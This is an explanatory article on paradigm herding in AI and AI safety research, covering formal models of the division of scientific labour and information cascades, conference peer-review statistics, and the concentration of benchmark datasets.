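# Publication incentives and paradigm herding in AI and AI safety research

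## What is paradigm herding, and how does it differ from agreement?

Paradigm herding occurs when more researchers work on an approach than would if they followed their own beliefs about its merits. It can happen in any science. In artificial intelligence (AI), critics worry about herding around deep learning, the family of methods that dominates the field, and large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They also worry that AI safety research, the much smaller body of work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is concentrated on a few agendas.

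A field may be herding if most of its researchers say in private that it puts too much effort into one approach, but the next year they put in as much effort as before, or more. This would be strange if researchers simply worked on whatever looked most promising to them. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. They asked researchers whether their field focused too much on making models bigger and how many of their colleagues would agree.

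### Paradigms and agreement

A paradigm is a shared set of methods, problems and standards of success that guides a field's work. Thomas Kuhn gave the word this meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses in which he used it. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a field's members are jointly committed to, including theories, values and instruments. In the narrow sense, it is a single admired achievement that others copy, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Such an achievement suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and sets the standard for judging solutions.

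Deep learning fits the description well. Researchers train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers, by adjusting the numbers until the network's outputs fit many examples, rather than by writing out rules. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and then usually trained further to follow instructions. Much of the improvement in these models has come from scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters. Researchers usually judge success by a benchmark, a fixed task and dataset on which they score and rank methods. There are other ways to build AI. For example, a program can reason from logical rules, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with an older technique that searches through possible moves.

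A paradigm is not a sign of trouble in a field. Kuhn thought a science could make steady progress only if its members were strongly committed to a common framework. Without one, rival schools devote much of their energy to arguing over fundamentals, until one school solves a shared problem impressively enough to draw people away from the others. Persuasion of this kind can bring a field close to a monoculture, in which one approach has displaced nearly all others, without any herding. A field can also look varied and still have more people working on its leading approach than would do so if they followed their own opinions. Counting how many researchers work on each approach therefore cannot show whether they are herding. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, argues for more variety in AI but also concedes that concentration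 on deep learning may simply be saving researchers from dead ends.

### Three causes of concentration

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 70 think approach A is more promising and 30 think approach B is. If they all followed their own judgment, 70 would work on A, but 95 do. The additional 25 are herding, because they work on A despite thinking B is more promising. Some of them would move to B if hiring committees valued papers on B as much as papers on A. Others aren't worried about hiring, but their department's machines and software can only run A.

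The example contains three causes, which call for different remedies. *Conviction* is the belief that the approach is the best one. *Reward* is the papers, grants and jobs that go to people who use it. *Constraint* is how well the approach suits the available tools, data and computing power. Reward and constraint both produce herding as defined here, if an approach's "merits" are what it could achieve with resources as good as its rivals'. But a prize for work on B would move only the researchers who had stayed away from B because of reward.

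A newcomer may believe in A mainly because so many capable people already work on it. Formal models of herding often start from this kind of second-hand belief. It is still belief, but a crowd that forms this way contains less independent judgment than one would expect from its size.

Rewards may lead some researchers to cynically write about a fashionable topic they doubt. The OECD essay describes teams that race for the best score on a benchmark and so have little reason to explore a second-tier technique with uncertain benefits. But rewards can also shape research without anyone deliberately pursuing them. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) describes how this happens with sloppy research methods. Laboratories that publish more train more students who go on to found laboratories, and researchers elsewhere imitate the prestigious ones, so habits that raise the publication count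 spread without anyone cheating or scheming. The paper is about false findings, and extending it to the choice of topic is an inference, but the same steps do apply. If work on A is easier to publish, A's practitioners will train more of the next generation, even if all of those new researchers are sincere.

The clearest example of constraint in AI's history is the hardware behind deep learning. Deep learning needs a great deal of parallel arithmetic, and graphics processing units, which manufacturers designed for computer games, happened to do it cheaply. The OECD essay even suggests that other techniques might have prevailed without them, though nobody can test this. Once one design has an edge, people have more reason to build software, datasets and skills around it, and each addition makes rival designs less attractive by comparison. Today's constraint is therefore partly the result of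 earlier conviction and reward.

### How an AI research career works

How rewards could influence a researcher's choice of topic depends on what the researcher needs to stay in the field. Researchers mostly need papers, and this need can start before the PhD. 侯 (2026) reported in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* that Chinese academics launched a "slow research" appeal in the autumn of 2026, urging university teachers not to admit graduate students based on their number of papers.

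Researchers usually first release a finished paper as a preprint, a version made public before any reviewer has approved it. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free repository for many sciences, where volunteer moderators screen papers but do not referee them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that AI tools account for part of the rise. In October, arXiv began to limit how often each person may submit; the science blogger telescoper (2026) puts the initial limit at two papers a month.

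Researchers in most sciences submit their papers to journals, but AI researchers more often submit theirs to one of three large annual conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) or ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Other researchers review the papers unpaid. At NeurIPS, about three reviewers read each paper, and a more senior researcher, called an area chair, weighs their scores. ICLR hides authors' and reviewers' names from each other, but it allows preprints, so a curious reviewer can often find out who wrote a paper.

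Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), and the conference accepts about a quarter. ICLR (2026) reports 5,355 acceptances from 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew several thousand of those submissions and the organisers rejected others without judging their merits, so the acceptance rate among the remaining papers was nearer 39%.

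Having papers accepted at conferences affects a researcher's career. In explaining their rules for 2027, ICLR's organisers say that one purpose of peer review is to help institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure (a permanent university post), grant money and computing power. A paper's importance may take years to emerge, but committees have to decide sooner. Accepted papers therefore count when departments hire new PhDs, when colleagues vote on tenure, and when panels award grants for students and equipment. Citations from later papers serve as a second measure, but they build up more slowly. Companies that recruit researchers look at both.

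The same organisers say that reviewers judge correctness and significance. They describe correctness as mostly objective, though laborious to check, and significance as "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's shared taste in problems and solutions. Judgments of significance can therefore let a paradigm influence which work is rewarded without anyone intending it. Reviewers who share a paradigm share a sense of which results are interesting, so even their honest reviews will tend to favour work that the paradigm makes interesting. Because one acceptance counts again at each later stage, even a slight preference could add up over a career.

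*Rejoinder* (2026) observes that frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, release much of their research as reports without waiting for peer review. Their researchers depend less than academics do on the taste of anonymous reviewers, and more on the priorities of an employer that has already invested heavily in one approach.

### Telling the causes apart

All three causes can produce the same crowd, so the size of the crowd can't distinguish them. Private opinion is another source of evidence. If most of the people who work on A rate B higher when they answer anonymously, conviction cannot be why they work on A.

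A researcher can think A is the best approach and still think that 95% of the field is too many people working on it, much as an investor can like a company without wanting to put the whole fund into its shares. A complaint of "too much focus on A" is therefore weaker evidence of herding than it first appears. Asking people what they would work on if papers, money and equipment were equally easy to get for any approach would give better evidence. Researchers' beliefs about each other's opinions also matter. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids a topic they think is important because they expect the community not to value it and reviewers to reject it. That expectation could keep people from working on the topic even if it is wrong.

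Surveys can also miss herding that works through selection, because they reach only the people who are in the field now. If those who preferred B failed to get jobs and left, the remaining members will believe in A and work on A, which will look like agreement even though rewards determined who stayed. Training has a similar effect, since on Kuhn's account learning to share the field's commitments is a central part of becoming a scientist. Only records of who applied, who succeeded and who left could reveal herding through selection.

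A more direct test is a change in rewards that leaves beliefs unchanged. Suppose a major conference opens a track for papers on B in a year with no new results about B. If submissions on B jump, some people had wanted to do that work and were waiting until it would earn them credit. Real cases are rarely this clean. A new grant programme pays for computers as well as careers, so it also loosens constraint, and an announcement from a respected funder may itself persuade people that B is promising. The most useful cases are those in which an institution changes only how it gives credit.

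Constraint can be tested in a similar way, by checking whether researchers move to B after someone releases free software or a large dataset that suits it. Comparing researchers can also help. If reward keeps people on A, tenured professors should stray from it more often than their students do. If constraint keeps them there, groups that can afford to build their own tools should stray more often than groups that can't. Conviction alone gives no reason to expect either pattern, though a professor who won tenure by working on A may have come to believe in it along the way.

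### AI safety research

Everything so far applies to AI safety research, whose members often publish at the same conferences and compete for some of the same jobs. Its largest technical part is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The main technical agendas are these:

- *Training from human feedback*: people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.
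- *Interpretability*: researchers try to explain what a model does by examining what happens inside it.
- *Evaluations*: testers probe a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, ideally before its release.
- *Scalable oversight*: researchers look for ways in which people can check the work of systems more capable than they are, often with other AI systems as assistants.
- *Theoretical work*: researchers use mathematics and philosophy to ask what would be true of very capable systems in general, including ones that nobody has built yet.

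A focus on large language models is weaker evidence of herding in safety research than in the rest of AI. A safety researcher may think deep learning is a poor route to machine intelligence and still study these models, because they are the systems that companies are building and people are using. Safety researchers may therefore have concentrated on language models by following the industry rather than one another. The division of people and money among the five agendas is a better place to look for herding, because safety researchers and their funders have more choice there.

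## How can sensible individual choices crowd a field onto one approach?

A field can crowd onto one approach even if its members are all honest, well informed and good at reasoning. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of how this happens. In each model, researchers choose between approaches, given some assumptions about what they know and what they gain if an approach works. The models reach different results on whether a field left to itself will concentrate too much, depending largely on how the field shares out credit and how much of each other's evidence researchers can see.

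### Dividing people between two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagines a morning in 1787 when the evidence favours the phlogiston theory, which holds that burning things give off a special substance, by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the two numbers. If chemists always work on the better-supported theory, every chemist in Europe works on the phlogiston theory until the news arrives, and none does afterwards. Each chemist has reasoned correctly, but with odds this close the community would be better off with some people working on each theory.

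For example, suppose that putting everyone on one theory is worth 1 if the theory is true and −1 if it is false. If the favourite has a 51% chance of being true, putting everyone on it is worth only 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. If the community splits instead, the true theory may overcome its outstanding problems while its rival fails to, which settles the dispute. Even if that outcome has only a 50% chance and is worth only 0.1, splitting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This calculation relies on Kitcher's optimistic assumption that a false theory never overcomes all its problems.

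Kitcher models the choice between methods with a *return function*, which gives a method's chance of success for each number of people working on it. The chance rises as more people join, then levels off at a maximum. Once a method is crowded, an additional person may improve the field's overall chance of success more by working on a rival method. Dividing people between methods is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the field is large, when each method's chance of success rises quickly with effort, and when the methods have similar maximum chances.

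Suppose that 100 researchers agree about two methods. Method A succeeds with chance 0.8n/(n + 10) if n people work on it, and method B with chance 0.3n/(n + 10). Ten people are enough to give either method half its full promise, and each further person adds less. (Kitcher assumes for simplicity that his two methods can't both succeed. Here both can, and independently of each other.)

If everyone picks the more promising method, all 100 work on A. But suppose they want credit, and the people on a successful method share the credit for it equally. Someone on A can then expect 0.8/(n + 10) of a prize, where n is the number on A, and someone on B can expect 0.3/(m + 10), where m is the number on B. As more people join A, each person's expected share there shrinks. When about 77 people work on A and 23 on B, the expected shares are equal and nobody gains by moving.

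| What determines the split | On A | On B | Expected number of successes | Chance that at least one method works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 0.73 | 72.7% |
| Researchers seek equal shares of credit | 77 | 23 | 0.92 | 76.9% |
| The same, but B's reward is halved | 91 | 9 | 0.86 | 76.0% |
| A planner maximises expected successes | 64 | 36 | 0.93 | 76.4% |

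In this example, the field does better when researchers are ambitious than when they only want to use the best method, which was Kitcher's main point. But 13 more ambitious researchers still choose A than the planner would assign to it. The 77th person on A raises its chance of success by only about 0.001 but can expect about 0.009 of a prize, nearly all of it from colleagues' shares. A 24th person on B would raise B's chance of success by almost 0.003.

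If reviewers and employers start to give a success on B half as much credit, only about nine people keep working on it. The other 14 move because of reward alone, since nobody has changed their mind about either method. Everyone in the example thinks A is more promising, yet 23 of them have a good reason to work on B, so even a field in complete agreement should divide its work between the methods. That split is the baseline for judging whether a crowd is herding.

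B loses more than half its people, but the chance that at least one method works falls by less than a percentage point, because the nine who remain still achieve nearly half of B's full promise. The small drop depends on the first few people being the most useful.

Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass. Suppose that method A reaches its full 0.8 chance of success, and B its full 0.3, only once 20 people work on it, and that the first few people achieve very little. (With n people, for n below 20, the chance of success is the full chance times (3n² − n³/10)/400.) If all 100 people start on A, each can expect 0.008 of a prize. Someone who switches to B alone can expect about 0.002, so nobody switches, even though having at least 20 people on each method would raise the chance of at least one success from 80% to 86%. If five people switched together, each could expect more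 than 0.009, and others would then follow until about 27 worked on B. Kitcher thought powerful laboratory directors could help here because they can take their students with them.

When an approach needs a critical mass of researchers, unequal rewards do much more harm. Halving B's reward then empties it, because people keep gaining by leaving until nobody is left. Restoring the reward doesn't bring them back, since the first person to return would face the same poor odds as anyone who switches alone. A field could therefore be stuck on one method because of a prejudice it gave up long ago.

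### Credit for being first

Scientists usually assign credit by the *priority rule*, under which the first to make a discovery gets most of the credit and others close behind get little. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, treats the rule as a way to allocate people and resources among research programmes. On this account, the rule works especially well when a second success would add little to the first. For instance, once one laboratory has worked out a molecule's structure, the world gains little if another does the same.

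If a second success adds nothing, the best split in the example is the one that maximises the chance that at least one method works. That split puts 77 or 78 people on A, almost exactly as equal sharing does. A strict priority rule, which credits only the first group to succeed, puts somewhat more people on A. If either group is equally likely to be first when both methods succeed, the split is about 85 to 15, because someone on B is likely to face a successful rival, while someone on A seldom does. The chance that at least one method works is still 76.7%, so the rule comes close to the ideal when its assumptions hold.

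In practice the rule is milder. Stein (2021) studied races between scientific teams and found that the losers kept most of the rewards. Teams that a rival had beaten to publication were 2.5% less likely to publish at all and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 20% fewer citations. The effect on academic careers was modest. If losers keep this much, the split in the example would be closer to 77 than to 85.

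In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), Romero challenges the assumption that a second success adds little, arguing that it takes for granted that findings hold up when others repeat the work. If many don't, a second team that checks the first does valuable work that the priority rule discourages. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020), Rubin and Schneider point out that credit also depends on how news of a discovery spreads through a community, which can put some researchers at a disadvantage. Strevens had hoped that the priority rule would draw resources away from fashionable ideas with too many followers, but later examined how it can fail to do so (*Herding and the quest for credit*, 2013).

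Researchers' attitude to risk also affects which method they choose. At the 77–23 split, someone on A has a 71% chance of being on a successful method and someone on B has a 21% chance, but the expected credit is the same because fewer people would share the credit for B. A researcher with a permanent post may not mind the difference in risk, but one who needs a success before a three-year contract ends will choose A. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg, 2013) modelled communities whose members were reluctant to take research risks and found that herding was surprisingly robust. Rewards for risky work had a small but significant effect on the community's progress.

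### Copying people who may know more

The researchers in these examples all know the odds. More often, each researcher has some private evidence, such as a promising pilot experiment, and has to guess what the others know from what they work on. An *information cascade* is a series of choices in which each person ignores their own evidence and copies earlier choices. Two papers described the idea independently in 1992.

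Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. At the start, everyone thinks there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first, and goes there. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out their own tip for B. That leaves the original 51%, so they go to A too. They would have done so whatever their tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and is in the same position as they were. All 100 people end up in what is almost certainly the worse restaurant. Each made the best choice they could, but because 99 of them ignored their own tips, the people after them could not learn what those tips were.

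Cascades can happen without such bad luck. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculate how often a herd settles on the wrong option. Suppose that one of two options is better, that each is equally likely to be the better one, and that each person gets a private signal that is right two times in three. People choose in turn, seeing earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

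1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second person does the same if their signal agrees with the first person's choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.
3. If the first two have made the same choice, their example outweighs any single contrary signal. The third person copies them regardless, and so does everyone after that.
4. If the first two have made different choices, the third person knows that their signals differed, and the process starts again.

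The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and different with probability 4/9. When they differ, the second person flips a coin and so copies the first half the time. The first person is as likely to be wrong as right in these cases, so this adds 1/9 to the probability of each kind of herd. After two people, a right herd has formed with probability 5/9, a wrong herd with probability 2/9, and no herd with probability 2/9. The process starts again whenever no herd has formed, so the crowd eventually settles on the wrong option with probability (2/9)/(5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

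A person acting alone on one signal would be wrong 33% of the time, so the whole crowd does hardly better than one member would alone. If 100 people had pooled their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. The herd also forms quickly: the chance that it hasn't formed after ten people is about 1 in 1,800.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also find that a well-informed leader can leave the group worse informed. If the first person's signal is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person copies at once, and the herd is based on a single signal. If it is slightly less reliable, the second person uses their own signal, giving later people more information. The paper applies this to scientific theories. Even physicists can't check the evidence for every major theory, so they have to rely on other people's decisions, and a theory's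 success may depend on the reputation of whoever adopted it first.

A cascade is fragile, unlike a crowd that needs a critical mass to leave. Later followers add no evidence beyond what the first few had, so one public result can be enough to make people consult their own signals again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right three times in four, the thousandth person finds a herd already on the correct choice 81% of the time without public results, and 98% of the time with an average of ten along the way.

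Credit for originality also weakens cascades. In the basic models, a correct choice earns the same reward however many people have already made it. Banerjee considers a larger prize for the first person to choose correctly, which he suggests is realistic in academia. More people then follow their own evidence. But a large enough crowd is very persuasive, and people still join it unless followers receive a much smaller prize than the pioneer.

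In a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, researchers repeatedly try whichever of two methods currently looks better to them, share the results with their contacts, and revise their opinions. If everyone hears every result at once, a few unlucky early trials can turn the whole community against the better method, and nobody then produces the results that would correct the mistake. Communities in which each person hears from only a few others take longer to agree, but they more often agree on the better method. They preserve what Zollman called "transient diversity", a variety of opinion that lasts long enough for evidence to build up and then disappears. Stubborn individuals can have the same effect, though a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models by Kitcher, Strevens, Zollman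 and others, likewise attributes many of the benefits of dividing labour to differences among researchers.

### Benefits that go to somebody else

Economists who model the direction of innovation mostly predict too much concentration, because whoever keeps an alternative going seldom gets the full benefit. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) apply three of these models to AI in *A narrowing of AI research?*

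In Daron Acemoglu's model (2011), researchers can improve the dominant technology or preserve a second-tier alternative. Improving the dominant technology rewards the researcher at once. Improving the alternative rewards the researcher only if the world later needs it, and by then somebody else may have improved it further. Suppose the need arises in ten years and a rival has a one-in-five chance of overtaking the work each year. The original researcher then has only about an 11% chance of still being ahead. Society benefits even from work that has been overtaken, because others built on it, but the original researcher gets nothing for that.

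Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani (2016) find that competition draws too many people into areas that seem to offer high returns, where they mostly take discoveries from one another. Other areas get too little exploration, and their problems remain unsolved. The extra 13 people on method A are a small example of this crowding, since each gained mainly at colleagues' expense.

Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus (2017) consider discoveries that build on each other. Suppose a firm can pursue either a quick result worth 10, which leads to nothing further, or a result worth 2 that makes possible a follow-up worth 20. The second route is better for society because it is worth 22 in all. But if ten equally capable firms would race for the follow-up, the firm that made it possible can expect only 2 + 20/10 = 4, so it chooses the quick result. A firm that could keep the follow-up for itself would choose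 the second route. The model therefore predicts that firms will most neglect discoveries whose main value is in the work they make possible for others.

Researchers' choices are further constrained when an approach becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which adds to the concentration. Banerjee found that when this effect is very strong, everyone makes the same choice. Klinger and colleagues give the example of nuclear reactors, where early military demand favoured a light-water design and the industry stayed with it although it was less suitable for civilian use.

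### When members of a paradigm choose their successors

Researchers choose what to work on, but established researchers also choose who stays in the field. In *Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat (2018) model a field with two paradigms, one closer to the truth than the other. Tenured researchers decide which younger ones get permanent posts, and they favour candidates who share their paradigm. But evidence counts against candidates who follow the worse paradigm. Akerlof and Michaillat define a field's *power* as the probability that it would deny tenure to such a candidate if nobody were biased.

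When power is high, the better paradigm gains ground as older researchers retire. When it is low, favouritism can outweigh the evidence, and the worse paradigm can keep its majority from one generation to the next. The field will then start moving towards the better one only if power increases. The historical cases in the paper suggest that power may be low because there is little evidence or because committees are reluctant to use it.

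This trap is harder to escape than a cascade. A single public result can break up a cascade, because people in it are only guessing what others know. The same result has much less effect when researchers who already favour an approach decide who joins them, unless they let the result affect whom they appoint. As in peer review, they can sincerely believe that the people they favour are better.

### Where AI departs from the models

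AI researchers see much more than each other's choices. They read one another's preprints, run one another's code and compare benchmark scores, so a pure cascade should not last long. This is a serious objection to the idea that deep learning became dominant through accidental herding. Deep learning's supporters can point to a long series of public results, and Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a steady supply of such results eventually leads a crowd to the right choice.

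But their proof assumes that public evidence keeps arriving whatever people choose. In research, evidence about a method comes mainly from the people who work on it, as in Zollman's model. A thousand papers on language models are little evidence of what an alternative would have achieved with the same effort. Public results are therefore good protection against overrating a popular method that doesn't work, but much weaker protection against neglecting an unpopular one that would. Klinger and colleagues recall that several key ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but that nobody could use them at scale until hardware, software and data caught up in the 2010s. Until then, public results would have given a misleading picture of what those ideas could do.

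In most of the models, approaches are also rivals, but AI researchers often combine them, as AlphaGo's designers did with deep learning and search. In the example with methods A and B, halving B's reward barely affected the chance that at least one method would work, but it cut the chance that both would work from about 15% to 10%. A field that could combine the two would therefore lose a third of its opportunities to do so. On the other hand, researchers who can combine methods can use an idea from B without leaving A, so counting people by their main method may exaggerate how narrow the field is.

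Researchers also differ in what they enjoy and care about, which the worked examples ignore. After B's reward is halved, each of its 23 original members could expect twice as much credit by moving to A. Anyone who likes working on B enough to accept half the credit will stay, and if all 23 like it that much, nobody will move. Kitcher mentions perseverance, personal loyalty and even political commitment as motives that can keep a neglected approach going.

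Differences in taste also make cascades less likely, because other people's choices are a poorer guide to one's own. But Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that newcomers may not know what their predecessors cared about. A student who sees many researchers working on language models may conclude that they all judged these models to be the best route to machine intelligence, when many chose the topic because it pays well.

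## How do conferences, peer review and benchmarks favour the leading method?

A leading method has an advantage at almost every step between an idea and an accepted paper, even if nobody involved is biased towards it. Suppose two PhD students each have a year to produce a paper. Ana wants to make language models better at answering medical questions, and Ben wants to build a system that answers such questions by reasoning from logical rules.

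Ana can download a trained model, the code behind earlier papers and the scores those papers reported, while Ben has to write most of his software himself. His system must then compete with *baselines*, the existing methods that a paper compares its own with, and other researchers have spent years tuning those. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, an ICML position paper, that anyone with a new approach has to recreate much of what the established one inherited just to make a comparison possible.

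Both students also need data to test their systems on. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) explains that a dataset becomes a benchmark when a team picks it, often for convenience, and the team's model becomes well known. Later teams then have to use the same dataset to compare their results. Ana's benchmark therefore probably suits language models, because people working on language models made it popular. Ben may know of a better test for his system. But the sociologist Bernard Koch, in an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), says that authors may need a widely recognised dataset for their work to seem legitimate, even if another fits the problem better.

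At the conference, Ana's reviewers have probably used language models themselves, while Ben's may have to learn about his method before they can judge it. Koch guesses that perhaps five graduate students could evaluate a typical contribution in detail by reading the paper and its code. But anyone can see that one number in a table is higher than another, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that reviewers who are short of time give too much weight to such easily checked signals.

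If both papers are accepted, Ana's will probably get citations sooner, because many people will try to beat her score and they will have a reason to cite her. Ben has to wait for someone else to take up his method.

### Why a small gain is the safest paper

Ana's safest plan is to beat the state of the art (the best reported score on a benchmark) by a small amount. She can quickly find out whether a change to the model helps, and try another if it doesn't. She doesn't need to persuade reviewers that the problem matters, because they have already accepted papers on it. A paper that explains why language models fail at some medical questions might be more useful, but its value is harder to show in a table.

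For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, which rank language models by benchmark scores or users' votes. All three who worked in natural language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with state-of-the-art models. Reviewers had asked one participant, who had no means of running a larger model, why they hadn't used one. None of the four who studied human–computer interaction or systems and privacy reported such pressure.

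A sample of eight students and postdocs, recruited through one university and their acquaintances, can't show how common the pressure is. A requirement to compare a method with the best one is also weaker than a requirement to beat it. Still, people in all the fields use language models, so the difference between the fields suggests that the pressure comes from reviewing customs. The pressure doesn't always push people towards what most others are working on, since one of the language researchers looked for topics that the leaderboards covered badly.

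Luck in reviewing makes modest papers an even safer choice. In 2014, the chairs of NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*) repeated the experiment with 882 papers from the 2021 conference and found that the committees disagreed on 23%. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

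Suppose every competent paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance, and Ana can write four modest papers in the time one ambitious paper would take. The four papers give her a 68% chance of at least one acceptance. The ambitious paper is unlikely to match that by itself, because committees find it hard to agree even about the papers they like most. In 2021, two committees chose from the same papers for special presentations. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

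These experiments do not show that reviewers favour the leading method. Disagreement may even help unusual work. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if reviewers make different mistakes, no type of paper will meet the same prejudice every time. They also warn that committees could agree perfectly by counting a paper's references and still be wrong. A taste shared by all reviewers would be more harmful than disagreement, and it would make committees agree. In 2014, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores was common to everyone who read a paper. Cortes and Lawrence call that half objective quality, but it would also include any shared fondness for certain methods.

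They also followed the papers for seven years. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected ones. Reviewers therefore seem better at spotting weak papers than at recognising influential ones, which is a reason for hiring committees to be wary of counting acceptances.

### How far research concentrates on a few datasets

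In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how heavily researchers rely on the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to datasets and to tasks such as recognising faces or translating text. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks from 2015 to 2020.

For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one, and corrected it for small numbers of datasets. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60, the value for a task in which one dataset accounts for 70 of every 100 uses and three others for 10 each. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

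Researchers also often borrow datasets made for other tasks. In half of the computer vision communities, at least 72% of dataset use involved borrowed data. Only about 7% of papers on image generation used datasets designed for it. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use across the whole catalogue. Natural language processing was a partial exception, with less borrowing and a smaller rise in concentration.

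These figures show how far a field's members share a standard of success. They don't measure how many methods the field is exploring, because researchers can test many methods on one dataset. Koch and colleagues consider some concentration healthy, since researchers can't compare results without common tests. Large datasets are also expensive, and some require data that only a few organisations have, such as recordings from self-driving cars. These constraints may explain much of the pattern. But the communities created plenty of their own datasets and used them less than borrowed ones, which fits Koch's remark about legitimacy. Koch told AIhub that the analysis shows a risk of distorted progress, not that distortion has occurred. The data end before today's language models became dominant.

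### Do benchmarks close a field or keep it honest?

Lotfi and colleagues use the term "exaptation tax" for the loss of ideas that may result when a field judges everything on benchmarks. In biology, *exaptation* is the reuse of a trait for something other than its original function, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way. Researchers designed a neural network called U-Net to outline structures in medical images, and others later made it the core of systems that generate pictures. But an idea has to survive until somebody finds its second use, and it may look uncompetitive in the meantime.

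One of their cases is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for NeurIPS. It became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. The case shows how a reviewer can underrate a new framework, but NeurIPS did accept the paper.

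Examples of this kind always involve ideas that survived, since nobody can list the ones that didn't. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. That is a reason to keep some variety, but it doesn't establish how much is worthwhile.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, is more concerned with what a high score leaves unexplained. If a team changes several things at once and the score rises, nobody knows which change was responsible. Reviewers also tend to treat size and complexity as signs of depth, which favours groups with a lot of computing power. Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to state an idea about how a system works, predict a visible pattern that would follow from it, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. Small models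 would often be enough for this. Diaz-Rodriguez also wants reviewers to stop rejecting papers mainly because they lack a record score. Like Lotfi and colleagues, Diaz-Rodriguez makes an argument without measuring how much good work reviewers now reject.

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that introduces his book *The Emerging Science of Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt agrees that benchmarks narrow research goals, encourage gaming and help large companies, but argues that they have also been remarkably good at ranking models. Although scores change from one dataset to another, the order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely matches their order on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained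 the best-known ImageNet models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

Without a common test, reported results can easily mislead. Orr and Kang describe an early character recognition program whose inventors reported 78.4% accuracy on handwritten characters. Other researchers reproduced the method, tried it on a shared dataset, and got 19.6%. A common test can also help little-known researchers, because a high score is hard to dismiss. Hardt mentions a recent case where "David beat Goliath" on reasoning benchmarks. Koch and colleagues add that small groups can enter a field more cheaply if a rich institution has already paid for the data.

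This defence is strong for methods that are ready to compete. If Ben's system beat the best language models on a respected test, reviewers would find it difficult to ignore. But the models that kept their ranking on ImageNot were all deep neural networks with years of work behind them, and Ben's method has had far less. Benchmarks can therefore help an outside method win once it is mature, but they can also make it harder for a new method to reach that point.

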